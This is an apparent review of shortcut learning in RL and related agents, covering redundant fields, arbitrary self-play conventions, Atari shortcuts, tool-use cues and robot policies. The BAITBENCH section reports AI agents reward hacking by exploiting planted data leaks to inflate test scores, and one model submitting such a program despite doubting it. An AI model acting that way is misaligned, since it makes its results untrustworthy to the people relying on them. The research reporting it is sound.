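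But the agent always starts in the same cell, and nothing in the maze is random. Once its policy is fixed, it is always in the same place at step 4, so the timestep alone determines both the best action and the reward. The agent can then follow a memorised schedule without looking at where it is. If anything delays it by one step, every later action comes one step too early. The example shows that such a policy can exist, not that training will find it. However, Ellis and colleagues had already trained policies in the game StarCraft that observe little besides the timestep.

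### Does wider experience help?

A correlation that depends on the agent's usual path should weaken if the training data include other paths. *Bad Habits* tests this in the Frozen T-Maze and two other small grid worlds, Key2Door and Diversion, with ten seeds each. In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key and then open a door at the far end of a corridor. In Diversion, a sign blocks the agent's usual row during the test.

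The researchers compared two common training methods, PPO and DQN. PPO learns only from data its current policy has just collected. DQN stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from samples of it, so its data come from a mixture of old and new policies. In all three worlds, PPO's test scores rose and then fell as the agent committed to one path, while its training scores stayed high. DQN still did well in both training and testing long after it had found the best policy.

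In the Frozen T-Maze, though, DQN's test scores stayed high when the replay buffer held 100,000 experiences but fell when it held only the latest 10,000. A small buffer soon contains only experiences from the newest policy. Keeping 10% of the agent's actions random prevented this drop with the small buffer.

Random actions also helped PPO in that maze. When the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one 20% of the time, test scores no longer fell. The same change worked in Diversion but did not in Key2Door.

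Figures from a follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), suggest why it failed there. The paper calculates how often an agent at the last location before the door already has the key, in a version where the agent starts near the key and can only move left or right. An agent that moves at random has the key 83% of the time, and one that chooses the best move 90% of the time has it about 99.9% of the time. With two possible moves, a well-trained agent still makes the best move about 90% of the time when 20% of its actions are replaced with random ones, so it would almost never see what happens at the door without the key.

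### Learning more from rare failures

The follow-up paper is about the size of each update. Methods like PPO make an action more or less likely according to a score. This score can be the Q-value, which is the return the agent can expect after taking that action in that state, or the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the return the agent expected before choosing the action.

Suppose an agent in Key2Door pays attention only to its location. At the last location before the door, moving right has a Q-value of 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't, whatever its policy. The advantages change as the policy improves:

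| Chance of choosing the best move | Chance of having the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values, every success pushes the agent towards moving right, and the rare failures barely push back because their score is 0. With advantages, the routine successes hardly count, and each failure counts for a lot. Suau proves the general rule

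advantage = (1 − p)(Q − Q̄).

Here p is the probability of this state-action pair among all the pairs that the agent's representation treats as the same situation, and Q̄ is the average Q-value of the other pairs. More common pairs get smaller updates.

In all three grid worlds, PPO agents did well in the tests when trained with advantages and poorly when trained with Q-values. This seems to conflict with the earlier paper, where PPO failed even though it normally uses advantages. Suau suspects that normalisation explains the difference. Most versions of PPO subtract the mean of the advantages in each batch and divide by their spread, so even a batch of tiny advantages produces full-sized updates. When he compared PPO with and without this step, the normalised version did poorly in the tests.

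Larger batches, which are more likely to include a rare failure, improved the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze. These are the same three grid worlds that the earlier researchers designed to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks.

### Messages that repeat the state

An exactly redundant field can affect learning even when its relation to the other inputs always holds. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023) isolate this effect in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*. They take an ordinary task in which the agent sees the full state s and append a message f(s), where f is a fixed function, so the agent observes (s, f(s)). The message has no effect on the rewards or on what happens next. They call the result a Cheap Talk MDP (Markov decision process, the standard model of a task with one agent), after the economists' term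 for messages that cost nothing to send.

The message is exactly redundant given the current input, so the best possible return is the same with or without it. Lu and colleagues also prove that any learner guaranteed to find a best policy in every MDP will still find one here, though perhaps more slowly.

Their Proposition 1 shows that the message makes no difference to a tabular learner, which stores a separate entry for every possible observation. With two states, A and B, and two messages, 0 and 1, the table has four entries: (A, 0), (A, 1), (B, 0) and (B, 1). If f assigns 0 to A and 1 to B, the learner only uses (A, 0) and (B, 1). A different f would make it use different entries. But as long as the entries for a given state start out the same, whichever entries it uses receive the same updates in the same order, and the agent behaves identically.

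A neural network has no separate entries. It uses the same weights in every state, so learning about one state changes its behaviour in others. A linear learner shows how a message can alter this. If x(s) is the list of input numbers in state s, an update made in s changes the prediction in another state s′ in proportion to

x(s)·x(s′),

the sum of the products of matching inputs. Appending a message adds f(s)·f(s′) to that sum. If the message takes similar values in two states, learning in one carries over more strongly to the other. If it takes opposite values, the carry-over weakens or changes sign, and progress in one state can undo progress in the other. In a table, this sum is always zero for two different entries.

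Lu and colleagues searched for message functions that slow learning as much as possible, and for others that speed it up. They scored each candidate by the average reward of PPO agents over a full training run. The tasks were Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart), Pendulum (swinging a pendulum upright), Reacher (moving a robot arm to a target) and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. In Cartpole, the agent saw four numbers describing the state and two that formed the message.

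Agents that received the harmful messages did far worse during training than agents whose messages were random functions of the state or all zeros. The helpful messages made agents learn faster, and in Cartpole they helped more than messages containing a trained policy's outputs. This is consistent with the idea that a message can help by shaping how an agent learns as well as by indicating which action to take.

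The researchers then divided the Cartpole agents' experience into ten parts, from the start of an episode to its end, and compared the updates that each part produced. Updates from early and late steps conflicted when the messages were harmful and tended to agree when they were helpful. The agents rescaled all their inputs, so the size of the messages can't explain the effect. The harm must come from how the messages vary across states.

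These messages are extreme cases. A search of this kind in Cartpole trains more than eight million agents, and ordinary timestep or distance fields aren't designed to interfere with learning. But unoptimised messages can also affect training. In Pendulum, random functions of the state improved training compared with a message of zeros, while removing the message made no difference. A redundant field can therefore raise or lower training scores, so a better score doesn't show that the field gave the agent new information.

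### When an uninformative field matters

Function approximation (using a network or similar model instead of a table) explains how a redundant field can change what an agent learns, but it doesn't explain all of the harm from removing the field later. Proposition 1 covers only training. If someone replaces every message with a new constant after training, a tabular agent will look up entries it has never updated and lose everything it learned, while a network will lose only as much as it depended on the message.

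How much a network relies on a field depends largely on how easily it can extract the field's content compared with the alternatives. Designers usually add fields such as a distance, a clock or the last action in Hanabi to save the network some work, which also makes the network more likely to rely on them. This reliance increases when a field is larger or appears more times in the observation.

Narrow experience matters only if the relation that makes a field redundant can fail. The timestep predicts an agent's location only while the agent follows its schedule, so random actions or a large replay buffer can supply counterexamples. But a distance computed from two positions always agrees with them, so exploration cannot teach the agent to prefer the positions. That requires a change to the observation, the network or the training method.

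## How do agents build conventions that others cannot follow?

In self-play, any code that two partners share earns them reward. Several codes often earn the same reward, so separate training runs may settle on different ones.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, the team receives that lever's reward, and otherwise it gets nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

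Agents that train together learn to agree on one of the nine levers that pay 1. These levers are interchangeable, so another run may settle on a different one. Two agents from separate runs match with probability 1/9, which gives an expected return of about 0.11.

| Lever the method leads to | Return with the training partner | Expected return with a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the nine that pay 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
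| The one that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out, so separately trained agents could all choose it. Self-play steers them away from it because its reward is lower. In an experiment with 30 seeds, self-play agents received a reward of 1 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with any other partners.

More training would not help. If both partners choose lever 3 and one switches to lever 7, the payoff drops from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch.

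The same argument applies to any game with interchangeable parts. Let φ be a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping levers 3 and 7. Hu and colleagues show that if both partners' policies go through the same relabelling, their score stays the same:

J(φ(π₁), φ(π₂)) = J(π₁, π₂).

Maximising J therefore can't favour a code over its mirror image. But relabelling only one partner's policy can reduce the score from 1 to 0 in the lever game.

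### A code for two cards

Codes built on an observation field work the same way. In an invented game, a receiver has two face-down cards, one on the left and one on the right. Exactly one is playable, and it is equally likely to be either card. The sender knows which card is playable but can only hint "red" or "blue", and the colours have nothing to do with the cards. The receiver sees the hint in its last-action field and plays a card. The team scores 1 if that card is playable and 0 otherwise.

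Two codes always succeed. In code A, red means left and blue means right. Code B swaps the meanings.

Let s be the probability that the sender follows code A on a given turn, and r the probability that the receiver does. Otherwise they follow code B. They succeed when they follow the same code, so

expected score = sr + (1 − s)(1 − r),

slope for s = 2r − 1,

slope for r = 2s − 1.

If s and r are both exactly ½, both slopes are zero and neither agent learns, but the slightest imbalance grows. If the receiver leans towards code A, the sender does better by moving towards A too, which gives the receiver a reason to lean further.

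With small, equal learning rates, the agents learn code A if s + r starts above 1 and code B if it starts below 1. The seed sets the starting weights, so it determines which code they learn. For example, a run that starts at s = 0.52 and r = 0.49 learns A, while one that starts at s = 0.48 and r = 0.51 learns B.

Self-play then scores 1 in every run. If half the runs learn each code, cross-play averages ½, as in the flag game, but each pair gets either every card right or every card wrong, depending on whether their codes match.

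With n cards and n possible hints, there are n! perfect codes. A receiver from another run links the sender's hint to the playable card with probability 1/n, so the average cross-play score falls to 1/n. In Hanabi, if the five colours stood for positions in a five-card hand, there would be 120 codes, and agents from different runs would agree on a hint's meaning only a fifth of the time.

*Off-Belief Learning* reports an experiment much like the two-card game. One player sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog and can signal with a light bulb. Her partner guesses the animal, and the team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The researchers trained ten pairs by self-play and then mixed the partners. About half of the combinations scored +10 and the rest scored −10.

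In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents that averaged 23.97 points in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play. To see why, they recorded how often each response followed each move by the partner. One agent hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card in its hand. An agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

The 12 agents came from four network designs with three seeds each, so these runs differed in more than their seed. An existing self-play agent, which the researchers chose for its good cross-play, scored 20.99 when paired with agents that differed from it only in their seed. It averaged 9.15 with 20 human players, who lost all their lives in 85% of the games.

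The gap also depends on the task. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, self-play agents average 172 points with partners they trained with and 36 with partners they didn't. In another kitchen, where partners must work out a signal as they play, the averages are 145 and −81. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that self-play driving agents trained from five random seeds did about as well with each other as with their own copies.

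### Reading the code without the field

Deleting the last-action field may not remove the code. Suppose the two-card game lasts four rounds, with new cards each round. The sender starts with four red and four blue tokens and gives each hint by using up a token of one colour. The board shows how many tokens of each colour remain.

Here are the first two rounds of two games played with code A. Each pair of numbers gives the red tokens and then the blue.

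| Game | Playable cards | Tokens at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Hint in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Left, then right | 4, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 3 | Blue |
| Second | Right, then left | 4, 4 | 4, 3 | 3, 3 | Red |

After round 2, the board is the same in both games although the hints differ, so a receiver without memory can't tell the games apart. A receiver that remembers the previous board can see which number fell and work out the hint. The field is exactly redundant for a receiver with memory, and both codes still succeed every time.

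But the code is now harder to learn. The field let the receiver simply connect one input to one action, whereas a recurrent network without it must also learn to store the old counts and compare them with the new ones. Until it can, its choice of card doesn't depend on the hint, so r averages ½. The sender's slope, 2r − 1, is then zero, and the sender gains nothing by hinting consistently. While the hints are inconsistent, the receiver gains little from learning the comparison. Agents may take much longer to find a code, or training may end before they do.

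In this game, deleting the field makes codes A and B equally harder to learn. Agents that do learn a code still average ½ in cross-play, so the deletion slows learning without making runs agree. It could make them agree only if some other strategy that every run would find became relatively easier to learn. In Hanabi, reading a hint as information about the cards it marks may be such a strategy.

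The appendix of *Off-Belief Learning* weakly supports this idea. It also describes Color Bot, and it attributes arbitrary conventions to the bonus for colour hints, whereas *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* attributes only inconsistent results to that bonus. The support is weak because all four k-level authors also worked on *Off-Belief Learning*, so the appendix is a second account of the same work rather than independent evidence.

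### Grounded information and arbitrary meaning

The grounded information in a hint is what the rules guarantee. In an example from *Off-Belief Learning*, a partner points out a green card, which is green whatever the partner had in mind. If the partners have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means "playable". This convention adds to the hint's literal content but still concerns the card the partner pointed out.

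Other conventions do not depend on a hint's literal content. The paper's example is "hinting red means play the second card", which could apply even when the second card is blue. A newcomer cannot work this out from the rules alone.

Bayes' rule shows where the extra meaning comes from. After seeing an observation o and a partner's action a, a player can judge how likely each possible state is by using

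P(state | o, a) ∝ P(state) × P(o | state) × π(a | state).

The last factor is the probability that the partner would choose this action in that state. A grounded belief leaves it out and uses only what the player has observed. In the two-card game, a receiver who sees a red hint could reach three different conclusions:

| What the receiver assumes about the sender | Probability that the left card is playable |
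|---|---|
| Nothing | ½ |
| It follows code A | 1 |
| It follows code B | 0 |

The rows share the same observation and differ only in the assumption about the partner's policy. An accurate last-action field can't correct a false assumption about what the action means.

Agents can achieve a lot without conventions. In the pet game, the first player can pay 5 points to remove a barrier so that her partner sees the animal. The team then earns 10 − 5 = 5 points without needing a code. In Hanabi, agents trained with off-belief learning to rely only on grounded information averaged 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. They could identify both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. Later versions that also made inferences from their partners' choices reached 24.10 in self-play, so conventions added about three points.

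### Codes that work on pure noise

Agents can also develop codes unrelated to what their designers wanted them to communicate. In a referential game, a sender sees a target image and sends a symbol, which a receiver uses to pick out the target. Researchers had hoped that the symbols would stand for things in the pictures, such as dogs or chairs.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, tested this with photographs of 463 kinds of object. Each round used two photographs showing different kinds. The sender knew which was the target and chose one of 100 symbols to send, and both agents earned a reward if the receiver picked the target. In one version, both agents saw the same two photographs. In the other, they saw different photographs of the same two kinds, so the sender might see one beaver and the receiver another.

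The researchers trained agents with 100 seeds for each version, then tested the best pair from each on new photographs and on random noise. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| Training | Test: same photographs | Test: different photographs | Test: noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Noise contains no objects, so the agents can't have succeeded by naming them. When the researchers switched the target to the other image in a noise pair, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. They conclude that the agents compared low-level properties of the two inputs instead of recognising what the images showed.

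In the same-photograph version, the shared details of the images act much like a leaked field. Both agents see the same picture in training, but two robots looking at an object from different places would not. Even when the agents were trained on different photographs, the best pair still succeeded on 87% of the noise inputs. That version was also much harder to learn. Only 19 of the 100 seeds reached a success rate of 80%, compared with 96 in the same-photograph version.

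In *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games*, Mihai and Hare (2019) tried altering only the sender's image. In their game, the receiver reads a message of up to five symbols and then picks the target from 128 images. They compare low-level codes to hashes, which identify a file without describing its contents. To detect such codes, they counted how many of the receiver's five highest-ranked images showed the same kind of object as the target. The count would be about 1 for a pure hash and 5 for a code that fully captured the kind of object.

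Their first experiments used a single trained model for each condition. Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, repeated them with seven runs each. These are the averages for agents that learned to process images from scratch:

| Change to the images | Receiver picks the target | Same kind of object in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 1.50 |
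| Noise added to the sender's image | 94% | 1.51 |
| Sender's image rotated | 92% | 1.59 |
| Sender's image rotated, with noise | 90% | 1.58 |
| Both agents' images altered independently | 72% | 2.00 |

Changing only the sender's image had little effect. Mihai and Hare suggest that the sender might learn to undo the change. Giving each agent its own random crop and colours raised the count more, but the agents found the target less often.

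Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, also gave each agent its own altered view and repeated the noise test. Their receiver chose from 128 images, so guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. On this test, agents trained on identical images succeeded 43% of the time with separate vision networks and 85% with a shared one. Agents trained on different views succeeded 0.8% of the time, the same as guessing.

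However, the agents trained on identical images scored 91% to 93% on new photographs, while the others scored about 82%. Anyone choosing by this measure would have picked the agents whose code also worked on noise.

All these experiments tested agents with their training partners. They show that a code can succeed without referring to the objects in the images, but they don't measure how well new partners would understand it.

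### When is a convention a fault?

A convention can be completely arbitrary and still be useful, as long as enough partners share it. Suppose a fraction p of possible partners in the pet game use the same light-bulb code as the sender and the rest use the opposite one. Signalling then earns an average of

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Removing the barrier earns 5, so signalling is better only if the probability p that the partner reads the code correctly is above 0.75. With agents from separate self-play runs, p is about ½, and signalling earns nothing on average. With partners who have agreed on the code in advance, p is 1 and the team earns 10.

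People often agree on conventions, and Chirra and colleagues argue that the usual definition of zero-shot coordination overlooks this. They give the examples of Hanabi players agreeing on how to interpret hints and footballers in a casual game deciding who will play in goal. They gave AI coding agents a written description of conventions that human Hanabi players use. The agents' programs played better with a bot that follows those conventions than existing zero-shot methods did.

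Skilled human players rely heavily on conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, studied 425 games from a website whose players publish and teach a shared system. For every card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. They subtracted the actual failure rate from this prediction. The difference was 26 percentage points for the human players and less than 2 for agents trained to use only grounded information. A partner who tends to hint playable cards would also produce a positive difference, so the difference may not come entirely from an agreed code.

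Some of the human conventions are as indirect as "red means play the second card". In the finesse, for example, a hint about one card tells the partner to play another. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which a player received a colour hint about one card and immediately played a different card that they had received no hints about. Judged by literal information alone, about 70% of these plays should have failed, but fewer than 6% did. Someone who had studied the published system would understand the hint, though a stranger would misread it.

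Removing a convention can also lower agents' scores. The same researchers took agents that had learned to treat a colour hint as a signal to play the card, and blocked them from playing it on the next turn. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later, so the hint still meant "play this card". When the researchers stopped the agents from ever playing cards that hints had identified only by colour, the score fell by 5.77 points. The agents had no chance to retrain, and retraining might have reduced the loss.

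Agents that agree on a convention in advance can still choose a poor one. *ConventionPlay* (2026) treats a convention as a set of policies that work well together and notes that some conventions yield much higher rewards than others. A policy can belong to several of these sets, and an agent with such a policy could adapt to its partner instead of always using the same code.

A shared convention also doesn't help if the receiver can no longer read the signal. If a receiver in the two-card game had only ever read hints from the last-action field, masking that field after training would cut the average score from 1 to ½, even though the partners still agree on what each colour means.

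## Where else have agents relied on such fields?

Researchers have measured dependence on particular inputs more thoroughly in video games, language-model agents and robots than in Hanabi. These cases show that a policy can come to depend on an input it did not need, but each has only one learner, so none can show how partners form conventions.

### The scoreboard in Sonic

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on Sonic the Hedgehog, a video game whose character runs mostly from left to right. The agents saw the screen, which has a scoreboard and timer in the top left corner, and earned reward for moving forward. The researchers trained the agents on 47 levels until they reached a reward of 5,000, then tested them on 11 other levels.

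To see what the agents responded to, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds. The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached 5,000.

The game is deterministic, so this agent could follow a memorised schedule of actions, as in the Watch the Time maze. Such a schedule is useless on a level with a different layout.

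An agent that saw only the scoreboard could succeed in training, but this doesn't show how much the other agents relied on the scoreboard when they could see the whole screen. A second experiment gives better evidence of that. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a simple network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a deeper one. The standard deviation between runs was 40. These agents could still follow the clouds, which slide backwards as the character advances, so the gains reflect only the harm done by the scoreboard.

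Song and colleagues also built a controlled version of the problem. In every level, the agent observes the same underlying state s through two groups of inputs. The first group, W_c s, is the same in every level, while the second, W_θ s, changes with the level number θ. Both matrices preserve all the information in the state, so within one level either group makes the other redundant.

Suppose the best action is Ps for some matrix P. Multiplying each group by the transpose of its matrix recovers s, so in a single training level the agent can produce the best action with

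a = αP W_cᵀ(W_c s) + (1 − α)P W_θᵀ(W_θ s)

for any value of α. This is the same ambiguity as with a feature and its copy, except that a new level changes how the second group encodes the state. Only α = 1 works everywhere. For a one-step version of the task, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a random start can't eliminate the second term. In longer tasks, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs.

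### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, a simple program moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a correlation above 99% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

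They noticed this because their agents acted on named properties, such as positions and distances, and they had converted the trained policies into decision trees that a person can read. In Pong, the tree chose actions from the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. The researchers suggest that the paddle is a more reliable guide because the ball flickers on the screen.

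They then made the opponent invisible without changing how it played. Agents trained on normal Pong now scored no better than random play, whether they received named properties or images. Yet saliency maps for the image-based agents had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles, so anyone relying on those maps would have concluded that the agents were tracking the ball normally. A saliency map shows where changing the image affects the agent's output, but not how the agent uses that part of the image.

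Hiding the paddle also produces images the agents have never seen, and a network may fail on unfamiliar images for many reasons. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used a milder change called LazyEnemy, in which the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. They read the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory and reset the opponent's vertical position to its previous value whenever the ball was approaching the agent.

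They tested agents trained on normal Pong with six algorithms. The score is points won minus points lost in a game to 21.

| Algorithm | Normal Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing. IMPALA changed little, although it was weaker than most to begin with. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its way of collecting data and its smoother updates may have helped, but they didn't test either explanation.

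The DQN result differs from the one in *Bad Habits*, where a large replay buffer protected DQN by preserving experience of other routes. In Pong, the opponent follows the ball however the agent plays, so a buffer of any size would contain almost no examples of the opponent and the ball moving separately. Wider exploration therefore can't fix this shortcut.

When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, their agents still learned to play Pong well. Without this field, the agents could win by returning steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach. The researchers also report that these agents could play against an invisible opponent, but this finding is less useful because hiding the opponent doesn't change what the agents receive.

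### Other Atari games

LazyEnemy belongs to HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games with one to four modifications each. They mostly chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, so that a lower score would point to a fault in what the agent had learned.

To check that people could easily handle the changes, the researchers recruited 128 participants online (another passage says 134) to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a modified version for another 15. Average scores were higher on the modified version in 13 games, including Pong, and lower in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Everyone played the modified version last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. On the same 15 modifications, IMPALA lost more than half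 of its performance in ten games, and the other algorithms did worse.

An agent's score can fall for reasons other than relying on the wrong input. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo must climb to her joey while monkeys attack her. PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0 when the researchers removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw. Delfosse and colleagues had already found that punching monkeys earns more points than reaching the joey, and that agents learn to stay and punch. Removing the monkeys removes the source of those points, so the problem is the reward.

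In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 when all the cars stopped. The agent may have been timing its moves by the traffic, or the scene may have been too unfamiliar. The cause is clearer in Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of blocks. PPO scored 391 with the original colors and 413 with red blocks, but only 4 with a red paddle and ball, so its policy depended on how the paddle and ball looked.

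In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in code that researchers can edit directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of these games also tended to do worse on modified versions. An agent that receives named object properties can train for 100 million steps in under 17 minutes on one graphics processor, which makes it practical to compare many seeds with and without a particular field.

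### Prompt cues that trigger a tool

The agents in *Spurious Tool Use* were language models that could search the web or run Python code. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for code. In the main experiment, they added a cue to every factual question but to no maths problems. One cue was a label resembling an entry in a web index, and another was an instruction to put the final answer between tags.

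After training, the model was tested on new maths problems with and without the cue. The web-index label raised the share of searches from 0.9% to 40.1% on school-level problems and from 2.7% to 22.6% on a harder set. A model can ignore a useless search result and still answer correctly, so a score based only on final answers may miss this behaviour.

The researchers varied the correlation for the answer-tag cue by also adding the cue to some maths problems. The table gives the percentage-point increase in searches when a test problem contained the cue.

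| Share of cued training prompts that were factual | Harder problems | School problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect disappears abruptly between 80% and 70%. But each row comes from a single training run, and all use the same cue, so the threshold could easily lie elsewhere for another cue or seed.

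Some cues had little effect despite a perfect correlation. The researchers also attached code-related cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems, but these barely changed how often the model ran code for factual questions. The model had improved little at maths during training, so it may not have formed a reliable habit that the cue could trigger. When the same cues accompanied factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, they increased searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. A cue therefore seems to have a large effect only when the model has learned the behaviour well and the cue's meaning suits that behaviour.

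Penalising unnecessary tool calls almost removed the effect. A second language model judged whether each call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the agent's reward by 0.5. The cues then increased searches by no more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on the maths problems stayed close to that of a model trained without cues. None of the maths problems in training had carried a cue, so the improvement carried over to a combination of cue and task on which the agent had never been penalised, though again with only one seed per condition.

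### Leaks planted in machine-learning tasks

Unlike the prompt cues, which contained no information about the correct answer, the data in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) reveal answers that a program should have to predict. AI agents were given tables with 50 numerical features and asked to write programs that predict a target. The agents could see their scores on a public test set and tried to improve them. A hidden test set without the leak showed whether the improvement was real.

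In one task, the rows belong to groups, as if several rows described the same customer. The target is

y = β·x + b + noise,

where x is the list of features, β is a fixed list of weights and b is an offset specific to the group. The features don't reveal b. But each row carries a group identifier, and the same groups appear in the training and public test data, so a program can look up a group and average its known targets. The groups in the hidden set are new, which makes the lookup useless.

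Another task has near-copies of the test rows in the training data. The third has random binary labels, so a program can only beat 50% consistently on the public set by fitting those particular labels.

The researchers ran seven agents and had two language models judge the final programs. On average, the judges classified 57.1% of the programs as exploiting a leak. The rate was 82.5% for the group identifiers, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips. Adding a rule against such leaks to the prompt lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3.

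Prasad and colleagues tested existing agents rather than training them, so their results don't show how training creates a dependence on a leaked field. The program an agent writes depends on the group identifier, but the agent itself is pursuing a flawed score, which the paper calls reward hacking. Some agents recognised the flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7% of the runs in which it used one, but submitted the program anyway.

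### Scenes that replace the instruction

Many robot policies learn by imitation. People demonstrate a task, and the network learns to reproduce their movements without any reward. In the two robot studies here, Xing, Luo and colleagues (*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, 2025) and Gerigk and colleagues trained their policies this way rather than by reinforcement learning.

Xing and colleagues taught a robot arm two instructions, each with demonstrations from a different camera viewpoint. When they gave the second instruction with the camera at the first viewpoint, the robot carried out the first instruction. It succeeded in only 20% of these mismatched trials. After they added demonstrations of a third task from both viewpoints, success rose to 75%, and a human observer's score for shortcut behaviour fell from 0.6 to 0.

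They explain the problem with a measure of how strongly task and viewpoint depend on each other. Suppose the training data combine two equally large collections that share no tasks or viewpoints, and that task and viewpoint are independent within each collection. The normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 for no dependence to 1 for complete dependence, is then

Ī = 4 / (C + 4).

Here C is the sum, in bits, of the task and viewpoint entropies in each of the two collections. With one task and one viewpoint per collection, C = 0 and Ī = 1, so the viewpoint fully determines the task. With four equally likely tasks and four equally likely viewpoints per collection, each entropy is 2 bits, so C = 8 and Ī = ⅓. The viewpoint still identifies which collection a demonstration came from, but this only narrows the task to four possibilities.

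More variety doesn't help if it is correlated with the task. In another experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on mismatched trials fell to zero.

Gerigk and colleagues turned such mismatches into a general test, in which each task appears with a cue that accompanied a different task in training. In one simulation, the robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right. The background was brown in every left-hand demonstration and white in every right-hand one. The test reversed these pairings, with a white background for the left mat and a brown one for the right.

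They record two results from the crossed trials: how often the robot completes the instructed task, and how often it attempts the task that matches the cue, which they call the shortcut rate. These are some of their averages over three seeds when the cue was the camera viewpoint:

| Policy | Success on familiar combinations | Success on crossed combinations | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
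| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| π₀ | 70% | 0% | 99% |

SmolVLA failed in 90% of the crossed trials but never attempted the wrong task. Success rates alone would have made it look almost as dependent on the viewpoint as π₀. All four policies learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone don't determine whether a shortcut forms. Gerigk and colleagues also reduced π₀'s shortcut rate from 99% to 0% by training it so that the task was harder to predict from its visual features.

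In a real-robot experiment, each task was paired with a cup of a different colour. SmolVLA-V1 followed the colour in 17.5% of crossed trials. When a blue towel in the background also marked one of the tasks, the rate rose to 100%. Only one policy was trained per condition, but the increase is consistent with the idea that repeating a cue makes a network rely on it more.

### Redundant, leaked or merely correlated?

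Few of these inputs are leaks, because in most of the experiments the agent could have worked them out, at least approximately, from something else it received in training.

| Input | Relation to the agent's other inputs in training | Kind | How the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer in Sonic | An agent with memory could count the steps | Redundant given memory | Reinforcement learning |
| Clouds in Sonic | They move as the character advances | Merely correlated | Reinforcement learning |
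| Opponent's height in Pong | The ball's path nearly determines it | Approximately redundant given memory | Reinforcement learning |
| Prompt cue on every factual question | The type of question determines it | Exactly redundant | Reinforcement learning |
| Prompt cue at 80% or 90% correlation | The type of question only makes it likelier | Merely correlated | Reinforcement learning |
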